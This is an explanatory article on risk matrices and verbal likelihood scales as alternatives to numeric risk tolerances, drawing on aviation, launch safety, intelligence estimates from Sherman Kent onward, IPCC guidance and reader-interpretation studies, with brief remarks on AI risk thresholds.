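# Risk matrices and verbal likelihood scales as alternatives to numeric risk tolerances

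## Numeric risk tolerances and their qualitative alternatives

A risk tolerance is a statement of how much risk an organisation will accept. It can be a number. For example, eCFR's *Safety criteria*, the US federal rules on rocket launches, allows a launch only if the expected number of casualties among the general public is at most 0.0001, or one per ten thousand launches. A tolerance can also be a phrase, such as "the chance of serious injury must be very low", or a position on a risk matrix, a coloured grid with severity on one axis and likelihood on the other.

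Intelligence analysts, safety engineers and computer-security teams have used verbal likelihood scales and risk matrices for decades, and AI developers have now adopted them. With a numeric tolerance, an assessor can check whether a risk estimate falls within the limit. A phrase or colour can serve the same purpose only if writers and readers understand it the same way, and a matrix is useful only if it ranks larger risks above smaller ones.

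### Risk, severity, likelihood and expected harm

Official definitions of risk have two parts, likelihood and severity. *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework for managing AI risks, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) adopts the wording of the EU's AI Act, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The paper's definition of harm covers damage or loss to people, property and the environment, as well as harmful social developments.

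Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens. Likelihood is how probable or frequent the harm is, and it means little without a period or unit of exposure, such as a year, a launch or an hour of flight. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a 2012 manual for information security, calls for assessors to specify the time frame. It also splits likelihood into the chance that an event starts and the chance that it does harm once it has started.

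An invented hazard shows how the parts fit. A waterworks stores chlorine next to a town. Its engineers put the chance of a large leak at 1 in 2,000 in any year, and the chance that such a leak drifts into the streets and puts people in hospital at 1 in 10. The likelihood of the harm is the product of the two, 1 in 20,000 a year. Suppose the leak would put 20 people in hospital. Multiplying probability by the size of the harm gives the expected harm:

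expected harm = 1/20,000 × 20 = 0.001 hospital admissions a year

A faulty pump that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of putting one worker in hospital also has an expected harm of 0.001. Expected harm cannot determine whether the waterworks should treat the two hazards alike, and neither can the official definitions, since "composite" and "combination" do not specify how to combine the two parts. Besides limiting expected casualties, the launch rules cap the probability that any one member of the public becomes a casualty at one in a million per launch, and they require separate protection against high-consequence events.

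Organisations estimate risks but choose their risk tolerance. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. It prescribes no tolerance for AI and leaves organisations to define a reasonable one where no law or sector guideline does. The natural comparison for a tolerance is residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards.

### One limit in three forms

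Suppose the waterworks sets a numeric risk tolerance: the probability of a chlorine release that puts members of the public in hospital must not exceed 1 in 10,000 in any year. This tolerance specifies an event, a maximum probability and a period. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 20,000 meets it, since that is half the limit.

The managers could instead write that such a release "must be very unlikely". This sets the same limit only if everyone reads "very unlikely" as 1 in 10,000 a year or less, which the wording doesn't specify. A reader who takes the phrase to mean 1 in 50 a year would approve a plant where a release is 200 times as likely as the managers intended to allow.

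Or they could colour a grid, with green for acceptable and red for unacceptable:

| Likelihood in any year | Minor injury | One worker in hospital | Members of the public in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Green | Red | Red |
| Unlikely | Green | Green | Red |
| Very unlikely | Green | Green | Green |

The line between the green and red cells is the acceptance boundary. In the right-hand column, it is equivalent to the 1 in 10,000 limit, again provided that somebody has tied "very unlikely" to that figure. The grid improves on the single sentence by setting limits for several severities at once, but it doesn't show how far below the limit a risk falls. A release with a probability of 1 in 20,000 and one with a probability of 1 in 20 million are in the same green cell.

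The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular on aircraft systems, *AC 25.1309-1B*, expresses a risk limit in words, as a number and as a matrix. Its gravest category of equipment failure is "catastrophic", meaning one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a failure must be "extremely improbable", which means that it is not expected to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of that type. The numeric limit is an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The matrix plots four severities against four probability terms, and a diagonal boundary separates "acceptable" from "unacceptable" combinations.

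A verbal limit defined over the life of a fleet and a numeric limit defined per flight hour are closely related but not equivalent, because the expected number of failures over a fleet's life depends on the fleet's size. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million flight hours. At a rate of one in a billion per hour, the expected number of occurrences of a given catastrophic failure over the life of the fleet is 0.09, so "not anticipated" is a fair description. With ten times as many aircraft, the expected number rises to 0.9 and the description starts to become inaccurate, even though the hourly rate is the same.

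The verbal terms were already in the requirements when the FAA began attaching probabilities to them in 1982, and the agency meant the figures to supplement engineering judgement, not replace it. It still treats meeting the figure as some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough. A result up to three times too high can still count as "on the order of" one in a billion. The launch rules also combine numbers and words. Alongside their numeric limits, they require an operator who relies on a flight hazard analysis to keep the likelihood of conditions that may kill or seriously injure the public "extremely remote".

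### Qualitative, quantitative and semi-quantitative methods

NIST classifies assessment methods by how they use numbers. A quantitative method uses numbers that keep their meaning and proportions outside the assessment. For example, one in 10,000 a year means the same in the waterworks' report as in an insurer's, and in both it is ten times one in 100,000. A qualitative method uses categories without numbers, such as very low, low, moderate, high and very high.

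Semi-quantitative methods fall between qualitative and quantitative ones and cause most of the confusion. They use bins, scores or representative numbers that have no fixed meaning outside the organisation that uses them, so another organisation cannot interpret a "risk score of 70" from that organisation's hundred-point scale.

NIST illustrates the idea with five bins: 0–15, 16–35, 36–70, 71–85 and 86–100. It notes that the difference between scores of 70 and 71 is fairly insignificant, while the difference between 36 and 70 is significant. This is sensible advice for readers who can see the scores, but readers who receive only a verbal label for each bin cannot apply it. They would see 36 and 70 both reported as "moderate", which hides a significant difference, and 70 and 71 reported as "moderate" and "high", which exaggerates a minor one.

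All of these methods still require judgement. NIST warns that quantitative assessments lose much of their rigour when they contain hidden subjective estimates, and that different experts can produce quite different qualitative results unless each level is clearly defined or illustrated with examples. Its simple remedy for qualitative assessments is to record the reason for each rating and combine ratings using a fixed table rather than by feel.

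### What the numerals on a scale mean

Numbers on a risk form often look like quantities but only name categories. The standard terms for this difference come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. His *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) responded to a committee of British scientists who had disagreed for seven years about whether a sensation such as loudness could be measured. It defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and argued that different rules produce different kinds of scale.

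He told the kinds apart by asking how far one can change the numerals without damaging the scale.

| Scale | What the numerals record | Changes that leave the scale intact | Example from risk work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any swap of one label for another | Hazard codes: 1 for fire, 2 for flood |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Minor, serious, severe |
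| Interval | Order and equal differences | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant (x′ = ax + b) | Calendar dates of incidents |
| Ratio | Order, equal differences and equal ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant (x′ = ax) | Deaths, money lost, probability |

On this view, a calculation is legitimate if its result holds under every change that the scale permits. The median of a set of ordinal ratings meets this condition, unlike the mean, because the same rating stays in the middle however the steps are renumbered, as long as their order is kept.

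Multiplying risk ratings doesn't produce a meaningful quantity either. If there are three leaks a year and each hurts two people, six people are hurt a year, and all three numbers are counts. On many risk forms, though, 3 stands for "possible" and 2 for "minor", so their product, a risk score of 6, doesn't count anything. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, observes that nobody would think of multiplying the words themselves, yet the same operation seems plausible once arbitrary numerals replace them.

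Besides lacking a unit, risk scores can rank hazards differently depending on the numbers assigned to the steps of a scale. Suppose a form rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. Hazard A has likelihood 3 and severity 2, so it scores 6. Hazard B has likelihood 1 and severity 5, so it scores 5 and ranks below A. Renumbering the severity steps 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 leaves A at 6 but raises B to 10, so B ranks first. The ranking reverses even though neither hazard has changed and the steps are still in the same order, which is all an ordinal scale specifies.

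The aviation terms show how far such numerals can stray from the quantities behind them. Number the FAA's four terms upwards: 1 for extremely improbable, 2 for extremely remote, 3 for remote and 4 for probable. Four is twice two. But each step up the FAA's scale multiplies the probability by about a hundred, so a "probable" failure is something like ten thousand times as probable as an "extremely remote" one. (Labels on a scale with equal multiplying steps behave like logarithms, which one may add but not multiply.)

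Stevens was less strict about this than some of his followers. He conceded that researchers often get fruitful results by averaging ordinal ratings, and he saw no good purpose in outlawing the practice. Some statisticians reject his classification more broadly. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that its modern users ignore both the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Despite this dispute, Stevens's point that averages of ordinal ratings are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal still applies to risk scores. Anyone who wants to do arithmetic with risk labels has to find out how large the steps are, and a scale made only of words doesn't include that information.

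### Why organisations use words and grids anyway

The most defensible reason to use a qualitative scale instead of a number is sparse data. A plant that has never had a large leak has no leak rate to report, and its engineers may feel more honest writing "very unlikely" than 1 in 20,000. Qualitative scales are also faster to use. A quantitative assessment takes expert time and sometimes special tools, and NIST accepts that the benefits may not justify them. Finally, risk matrices are easy to discuss. Krisper, who wants to abolish them, grants that they are simple to use, that their traffic-light colours need little explanation, and that people recommend them especially when there is little or no data.

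Some organizations are also reluctant to publish a numeric tolerance. A waterworks that publishes "1 in 10,000" has stated how much risk of residents being hospitalized it will accept, and a journalist or a court can hold it to that figure much more easily than to "very unlikely".

These reasons all apply to AI. Gipiškis and colleagues explain that deciding which risks are acceptable takes moral as well as technical judgement. Engineers in a mature field can sometimes use an approved standard to decide, but the group did not expect this to be possible for general-purpose AI. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, sketches the form a numeric limit might take: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Choosing X and Y is hard, and so is showing that a system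 complies. Many developers rely instead on capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before it counts as too risky. GovAI considers risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate.

Verbal likelihood scales come from intelligence estimates of the 1950s, when Sherman Kent of the CIA tried to tie phrases such as "probable" to ranges of odds. Risk matrices come from military and industrial system safety, especially the US defence standard MIL-STD-882.

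An organisation that adopts a risk matrix or a verbal likelihood scale needs to work in order. It first chooses the likelihood words, defines them, and tests whether readers understand them as defined. It then defines the matrix's categories, colours the cells, and tests whether the colours rank risks correctly. It makes sense for a manager to accept or refuse a risk because of its cell only after these steps. Readers outside the organisation have to judge a rating that somebody else produced, sometimes with little more than the word "low" to go on.

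## Writing a scale of likelihood words

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies concluded in an estimate that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had helped to approve the wording, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

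In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recounts that he then put the question to his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, the CIA body that had agreed the text. The lowest odds anyone gave were 20 to 80, and the highest were 80 to 20. Kent found this more disturbing than the misunderstanding with the State Department, because the board had been approving estimates for five months and its members might never have agreed on what those estimates meant.

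### Kent's table

Part of the trouble was the word "possible". Anything that is neither certain nor impossible is possible, so the word gives no odds, and adding "serious" only makes it seem to. Kent and another board member, the lawyer Max Foster, decided to use "possible" only for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to modify it. That ruled out "serious possibility", "just possible" and "a distinct possibility".

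They then tried to match other words to odds. They first took 11 phrases that seemed to express 11 degrees of probability and gave each a figure. This scale was too fine, because the evidence rarely justified such sharp distinctions and readers couldn't have inferred them from the words. On their second attempt they began with the numbers, settled on five ranges, and then named them.

| Term | Kent's figure | Resulting range |
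|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

Kent's scale has no term for some probabilities. A 15% chance falls between "almost certainly not" and "probably not", and a 1% chance falls between "almost certainly not" and impossibility. Kent also used the figures fairly loosely. He lists "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which centres on 30%, but tells readers that it means about one chance in four. That is still within the range for "probably not", and he didn't think the evidence could support much more precision.

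The table gives only a probability for each term, so a sentence that uses the term also has to state the event and the period. Kent's example states both: it is unlikely that Castro will try to shoot down a U-2 spy plane between now and November 1965.

### Why Kent's colleagues resisted

Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at the table and others ignored it. He called his more thoughtful opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". One of the poets accused him of giving language a "bogus precision". The poets valued phrases such as "may well" because a writer could use them to hint at odds without having the evidence to write "probably", and Kent objected to the phrases for the same reason.

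He conceded that many readers are poets too, and that a writer who chooses a word carefully may still fail to get its meaning across. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's survey from the same period, found general agreement about "probable" and much disagreement about other terms.

People, some of them senior, also kept adding synonyms. Kent remembered that "we believe" came from General Smith, who had set up the estimates office, and nobody would tell him that his revision broke the rules. Combining phrases caused another problem. If "we believe" means 75% and "likely" means 75%, "we believe it is likely" ought to mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, which is barely better than even. Kent answered that the introductory verb doesn't change the probability given by the likelihood word. Any organisation that writes a scale needs a rule like this, because cautious writers will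 always want to soften a bare "it is likely".

Other intelligence workers already used likelihood words in ways that clashed with Kent's. Photo interpreters wrote "possible" when one explanation of a building's function was more likely than the others they had considered. Military attachés graded reports from 1 to 6, with 3 meaning "possibly true." Kent gave up on printing his table in the back of every estimate and settled for winning over individual colleagues.

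A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, makes a similar complaint about the official US scale, calling it "restrictive and cumbersome". The contributor thinks analysts seldom consult it, and recalls debates over whether something was likely or very likely when the customer only needed to know that it was likely. The objection is fair if the customer wants a quick view over the telephone, but much weaker if somebody will compare the word with a risk tolerance, because the difference between two neighbouring terms may then decide whether a plant opens.

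### The current scales

US intelligence agencies must follow the scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. British analysts use a "probability yardstick", most recently set out in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a scale from Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. All three scales have seven main terms.

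| US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely, or improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to below 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
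| Likely, or probable: 55–80% | Likely, or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely, or highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to below 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The US ranges date from 2015. Later technical amendments, on matters such as analysts' training and the role of the ombuds, left them unchanged, but ODNI has announced that it is reviewing intelligence policies for compliance with "Executive direction". The IPCC scale is older, and Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both?* that the panel had not updated its framework since 2010 despite criticism. NATO intelligence doctrine has also paired words with ranges of probability, but a standards catalogue lists the *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (2016) as inactive. Anyone writing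 for NATO readers should use the ranges in the current edition.

The same word can mean different things on these scales. A 60% chance is "likely" to a US or British analyst and "about as likely as not" to an IPCC author. An IPCC author may call a 97% chance "likely", whereas a British analyst would call it "almost certain". The US and IPCC definitions of "very unlikely" both include an 8% chance, but only the US definition includes 15% and only the IPCC definition includes 2%. A report that uses a likelihood word therefore has to identify the scale, and preferably print it.

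The British scale also includes "realistic possibility", the kind of modified "possibility" that Kent wanted to ban. The yardstick gives this term a range, which solves Kent's problem for readers who have the yardstick. Other readers have to guess what the term means, much as the State Department did in 1951.

Kent noticed that words at the lower end of the scale can lead readers to overlook serious risks. A 30% chance of something serious deserves attention, but a reader told that it is "improbable" will probably dismiss it. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that readers may interpret a term differently depending on how serious the consequences are. They suggest stating a chance both ways, such as the chance of dying and the chance of surviving. For an unlikely disaster, the simplest remedy is to print the percentage next to the word.

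### Adjoining, separated and nested ranges

Each US range begins where the previous one ends, so there are no gaps between 1% and 99%, but neighboring ranges share an endpoint. A probability of exactly 20%, for example, is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". This hardly matters in a political estimate but could matter a great deal in a risk tolerance, so whoever writes the scale should specify which range includes the endpoint.

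The British ranges have gaps. No term covers 22%, for example. Most of the gaps seem reasonable, because someone judging the intentions of a foreign government will probably think in steps of five percentage points, and every multiple of five from 5% to 95% has a term except 50%. "Realistic possibility" stops just below 50% and "likely" starts at about 55%, so an analyst who thinks the chances are even has no official term for that judgment.

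IPCC likelihood ranges are nested, so anything "virtually certain" is also "very likely" and "likely". An author who calls a 95% chance "likely" is correct but withholds information, so Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to choose the most informative wording. They also describe the ranges' boundaries as "fuzzy", and they prefer a numeric range such as 90–95% to a word when authors know enough to give one.

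Nesting matters when a likelihood word serves as a limit. Suppose a regulator requires an accident to be "very unlikely". On the IPCC scale, where bands nest, this means a probability of at most 10%, which sets a maximum as a risk tolerance does. On the US scale, where bands adjoin, it means 5–20%, so a plant with a 1% chance of an accident would fail the requirement if it were read literally. No sensible official would read it that way, but an organisation with adjoining bands should write its limit as "very unlikely or lower" to make clear that it is a maximum.

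The scales also differ in how much freedom they give the writer. The US directive provides two sets of terms, strongly discourages mixing them, and requires a disclaimer from anyone who does. The UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) expects analysts to use the yardstick but accepts other wording if they state what it means.

### Keeping probability apart from confidence

A probability is separate from the strength of the evidence for it. Suppose engineers at the waterworks estimate that a pump with 20 years of maintenance records has a 30% chance of failing in the coming year, and they give the same estimate for a new type of valve that nobody has yet run through a winter. Both failures are "unlikely", but a few months of operation could completely change the estimate for the valve.

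Analysts call this second quality confidence. The UK government describes it as how sound and stable the basis for a likelihood judgement is, and has analysts rate it high, moderate or low. They consider the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then explain in a short statement where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it.

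People easily confuse confidence with likelihood. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* discusses a US estimate in which analysts judged "with high confidence" that Iran would lack the technical means to make a bomb's worth of plutonium until about 2015. They gave no likelihood and wrote that Iran "will not" have the capability, which implies certainty. They may have meant 80% or 99%, and readers can't tell which from "high confidence". To prevent this confusion, ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

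The US rules on confidence followed a serious failure, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which the National Intelligence University includes among estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress passed a law requiring reviews of how well intelligence products express uncertainty. The first version of Directive 203, in 2007, required analysts to state their confidence and explain its basis.

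The IPCC has five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose one by weighing the degree of agreement and the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence. Earlier IPCC guidance had given each level a numeric meaning, but Mastrandrea and colleagues removed the numbers and told authors not to treat confidence as a probability. Under their guidance, authors normally use a likelihood term only where confidence is high or very high. When the evidence is weaker, authors can report a confidence level or just describe the evidence and agreement, as in "limited evidence, medium agreement". They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

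That last rule is worth copying, because an even chance is a definite claim and people who know nothing about a hazard have no basis for making it. Every likelihood scale should have some way of recording that nobody can give an estimate, as Kent's did with the unmodified "possible". The IPCC's solution has not been easy to use, however. Janzwood reports criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently in the panel's fifth assessment, and that the distinctions between the three sets of terms (evidence and agreement, confidence, and likelihood) remain unclear.

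Jackisch (2026), in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, proposes letting confidence affect the probability directly. The analyst starts from the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in comparable cases, and then moves towards their own view of the case, going further the more confident they are. If the base rate is 10%, the analyst's own view is 50%, and the evidence is good enough to go a quarter of the way, the estimate is 20%. This gives confidence a clear role but risks counting it twice, because a reader who sees "20%, low confidence" might discount a figure that the analyst has already moved back towards the base rate.

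A risk tolerance can most simply set separate requirements for probability and for confidence in the estimate. The waterworks could require a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 a year and at least moderate confidence. Without the confidence requirement, a figure that is more or less a guess would pass as easily as one based on 20 years of records.

### The lowest value a scale can express

None of these scales works well for rare catastrophes. Suppose two disasters would each kill 100,000 people. One has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in the next year and the other has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year from the first and 0.1 from the second. A British analyst would call both a "remote chance", and an IPCC author would call both "exceptionally unlikely". The US scale strictly has no term for either, because its lowest band is 1–5%, and the nearest term for both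 is "almost no chance".

The waterworks would have the same trouble with its limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. On the British scale, a release at 1 in 20,000 and one at 1 in 50 are both a "remote chance", although only the first is within the limit.

The British government considers much rarer events when it plans for emergencies. According to a description of its national security risk assessment published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk should generally have at least a 1 in 100,000 probability of occurring in the next year to be included. The yardstick's "remote chance" goes up to about 5%, which is 5,000 times that minimum. If a pandemic and a meteorite strike are both described as a "remote chance", a minister learns very little about which to prepare for first.

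Intelligence scales have no separate words for tiny probabilities, for good reason. Analysts mostly have to judge whether something is true or will happen, and a yes is as interesting as a no, so the US ranges are symmetrical about 50%. Analysts' sources are also incomplete and sometimes deceptive, which makes tiny probabilities hard to defend. Suppose an analyst calculates a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, but there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100. The possible error adds about 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, to the overall probability, which is about a hundred times the calculated figure.

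Aviation regulators built their scale for the opposite purpose. Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, sets out the European version, which gives the average probability of a failure per flight hour:

| Aviation term | Average probability per flight hour (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|
| Probable | Above 1 in 100,000 |
| Remote | 1 in 100,000 or less, but above 1 in 10 million |
| Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million or less, but above 1 in a billion |
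| Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion or less |

The words are familiar, but the numbers are very different from those in the intelligence scales. "Remote" means 1–5% to a US intelligence analyst and no more than about 0.001% per flight hour to an aircraft engineer. Much of this difference comes from measuring risk per flight hour. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90,000 hours, so a failure with a rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour would occur an average of 0.9 times in its life. Calling anything more frequent than this "probable" makes sense over the aircraft's whole life, but would be absurd for the next hour of flight.

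The figure for "extremely improbable" comes from an acceptable level of risk, whereas Kent chose his ranges to suit the evidence and the reader. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the starting point is a limit of one accident per 10 million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. A typical large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Dividing the limit equally among them gives each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

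Engineers can't test an aircraft for a billion hours, but they can calculate an accident rate of one in a billion hours from the failure rates of its parts. If two systems each have a 1 in 32,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and an accident requires both to fail in that hour, the probability is about one in a billion. This holds only if the failures are independent, so the calculation would be wrong if a single fire could destroy both systems. The FAA doesn't require probabilities where it can't establish them. For example, so many factors can lead to an evacuation that the agency exempts certain cabin safety equipment from the probability requirements and asks instead for particular design features or reliability demonstrations.

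An organisation with a numeric tolerance can follow the aviation method and build its words around the limit. The waterworks might define the likelihood of a harm in any year like this:

- Likely: above 1 in 100
- Unlikely: above 1 in 10,000, up to and including 1 in 100
- Very unlikely: above 1 in 1,000,000, up to and including 1 in 10,000
- Extremely unlikely: 1 in 1,000,000 or less

These bands are logarithmic, with each boundary a hundredth of the one above and one boundary exactly at the 1 in 10,000 limit. A release at 1 in 20,000 is now "very unlikely" and one at 1 in 50 is "likely", so readers can tell from the words which plant meets the limit. The levels in military risk matrices also extend well below 1%. The fourth term is worth having only if the engineers' records and calculations let them tell a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 10 million. Otherwise, they should use only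 three.

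## Checking how readers understand likelihood words

The waterworks now has four likelihood terms with exact bands, but the definitions don't help readers who haven't seen them. A short questionnaire can show whether managers, regulators and residents take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 10,000 or less.

### How to test a scale

The tester shows each term to a sample of readers and asks for the lowest probability it could mean, the highest, and a best estimate. Context can change the answers, so each term is worth testing both on its own and in a sentence from a real report. Asking about a few terms twice, spaced apart, shows whether a reader gives the same numbers both times.

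The simplest result to report is the share of best estimates that fall within the official range. The spread of the best estimates shows how much readers disagree with one another. A measure of overlap also uses their low and high answers. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) divide the width shared by the reader's range and the official range by the total width the two cover. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 percentage points and together cover 19, so the overlap is 10/19, or about 53%.

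Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, object that this formula penalises precision. A reader who takes "even chance" to mean 45–55% when the official range is 40–60% has understood the term but scores only 50%. Mandel and Irwin instead divide by the width of the reader's own range, which gives this reader 100% and the previous reader 10/14, or about 71%. Their version suits a risk tolerance better, since a reader who stays inside the official range can't mistake which side of the limit a term falls on.

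Percentages work badly for rare events. Suppose nine managers at the waterworks give these best estimates for "very unlikely" in any year: 1 in 20, 1 in 50 (twice), 1 in 100 (twice), 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000. The official band runs from 1 in 1,000,000 up to 1 in 10,000, so only three of the nine estimates fall within it, and the median is a hundred times the top of the band. The highest and lowest estimates are only 5 percentage points apart, which looks like agreement, but the highest is 5,000 times the lowest. A questionnaire about rare harms should therefore ask "1 in how many?" and compare the answers as ratios. The published experiments are little help with rare events. Wark's form, for example, offered only multiples of 10%, and Mandel and Irwin used a slider from 0 to 100.

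The people who write the reports should take the test too. A manager who reads "very unlikely" as 1 in 100 will overestimate the danger of a release that the engineers put at 1 in 20,000, which is wasteful but safe. An engineer who reads it the same way will write "very unlikely" about a release at 1 in 100, and so approve a plant whose risk is a hundred times the limit.

A handful of colleagues is too small a sample, though a huge one isn't needed. If 60% of 25 readers answer within the official range, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way. With 100 readers, it is about 10.

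### What readers take the words to mean

Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts to put numbers on 41 expressions, and asked 63 policy officers in the White House, State Department and Pentagon about some of them. An expression counted as having a consensus if at least 70% of the answers were within 10 points of the most common one and fewer than 20% of people refused to give it a number. Only 16 of the 41 qualified. "Probably" was one of them, with 90% of analysts within 10 points of 75%. The share of answers within 10 points of the most common one was only 53% for "possibly" and 49% for "serious possibility", the phrase that had caused Kent trouble. The answers for "serious possibility" also had two separate peaks.

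This test was lenient, because a term could have a "consensus" meaning even if nearly a third of readers were more than 10 points away from it. The policy officers also tended to give lower numbers than the analysts. For "highly likely", the most common answer was 90% among analysts and 80% among policy officers. Wark ran the survey informally and could not rule out that people in the same office had agreed on their answers, which would make the consensus look stronger than it was.

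NATO intelligence analysts ran a smaller test on 23 officers, ranking from squadron leader to lieutenant general, who were all familiar with intelligence reports. The officers read versions of a sentence about a Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that differed only in the likelihood phrase, and gave a percentage for each. They largely agreed about "better than even" but differed enormously over many of the others. They already knew Kent's scale but evidently didn't use it. The sample is too small to establish a number for any phrase, but it does show that people who know a scale may not use it when they read.

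Such disagreements can go unnoticed. One intelligence analyst wrote that a ceasefire "could be broken within a week" and meant a 30% chance. A colleague who had helped prepare the sentence thought the chance was 80%. Both believed they agreed until somebody asked for numbers.

The problem continued after the Cold War. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) asked 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets to interpret the words of the British yardstick. Their median reading of "likely" was 70% and of "highly likely" 85%, both within the official ranges. But their median reading of "remote chance" was 30%, although the official range stops at about 5%, and individual answers ran from 5% to 65%. Their median for "highly unlikely" was lower, at 10%, although the official scale treats it as more probable than a remote chance.

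English was not the participants' first language, but the same would be true of many readers in a multinational company. The tendency also isn't confined to the Dutch. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, asked analysts how well various probabilities matched each term. The best match for "remote chance" averaged 23% among Canadians and 17% among Britons. Readers interpret extreme terms as closer to the middle of the scale, and the low end matters most for a risk tolerance.

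The Dutch participants were fairly consistent, giving a repeated word the same number 84% of the time. Much of the disagreement is therefore between people who each have a settled meaning for a word, and a definition in an appendix helps only if it replaces the meaning a reader already has.

### How context and wording change the reading

The same reader may also give one word different numerical meanings in different sentences. Wintle and colleagues cite earlier work in which interpretations changed with how memorable or severe the consequences were, so "unlikely" may not mean the same for an infection as for a death. Even weather forecasters, who are trained to tie particular phrases to particular numbers, vary as much as anyone else when the context changes.

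Part of the shift probably comes from base rates, since readers already have some idea of how often a thing happens. A waterworks manager whose pumps fail every few years may take "unlikely" to mean 20% for a pump failure, but 1% for a burst storage tank if no tank has ever burst. The effect of severity is hard to separate from that of base rates, because severe harms are usually also rare. A reader may give a fatal accident a low number because it is rare or a high one because it is frightening. If fear raises the number, a risk matrix will count severity twice, since severity already has its own axis.

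Readers' opinions about the subject can also affect how they interpret likelihood words. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people's interpretations of IPCC sentences varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Wintle and colleagues looked for a similar link between political orientation and best estimates for sentences from US intelligence reports, and found none. Perhaps readers adjust the meaning of a likelihood word only when they already hold a view on the question, as the neighbours of a chlorine store certainly would.

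Two phrases can also stand for the same probability but suggest different actions, an effect psychologists call directionality. "There is a small chance of a leak" draws attention to the leak and sounds like a reason for precautions, while "a leak is unlikely" draws attention to the leak not happening and sounds like a reason to relax. In one experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of being effective as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", even though a separate group had assigned the two phrases the same probabilities.

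A questionnaire that asks only for numbers can't detect this, because both phrases would pass. The tester should also ask whether readers would approve the plant, ask for more safeguards, or close it. It also helps to use phrases with the same direction at the low end of a scale, as the waterworks does with "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "extremely unlikely". The British yardstick puts "remote chance" below "highly unlikely", and the change of direction may be one reason the Dutch readers reversed the two.

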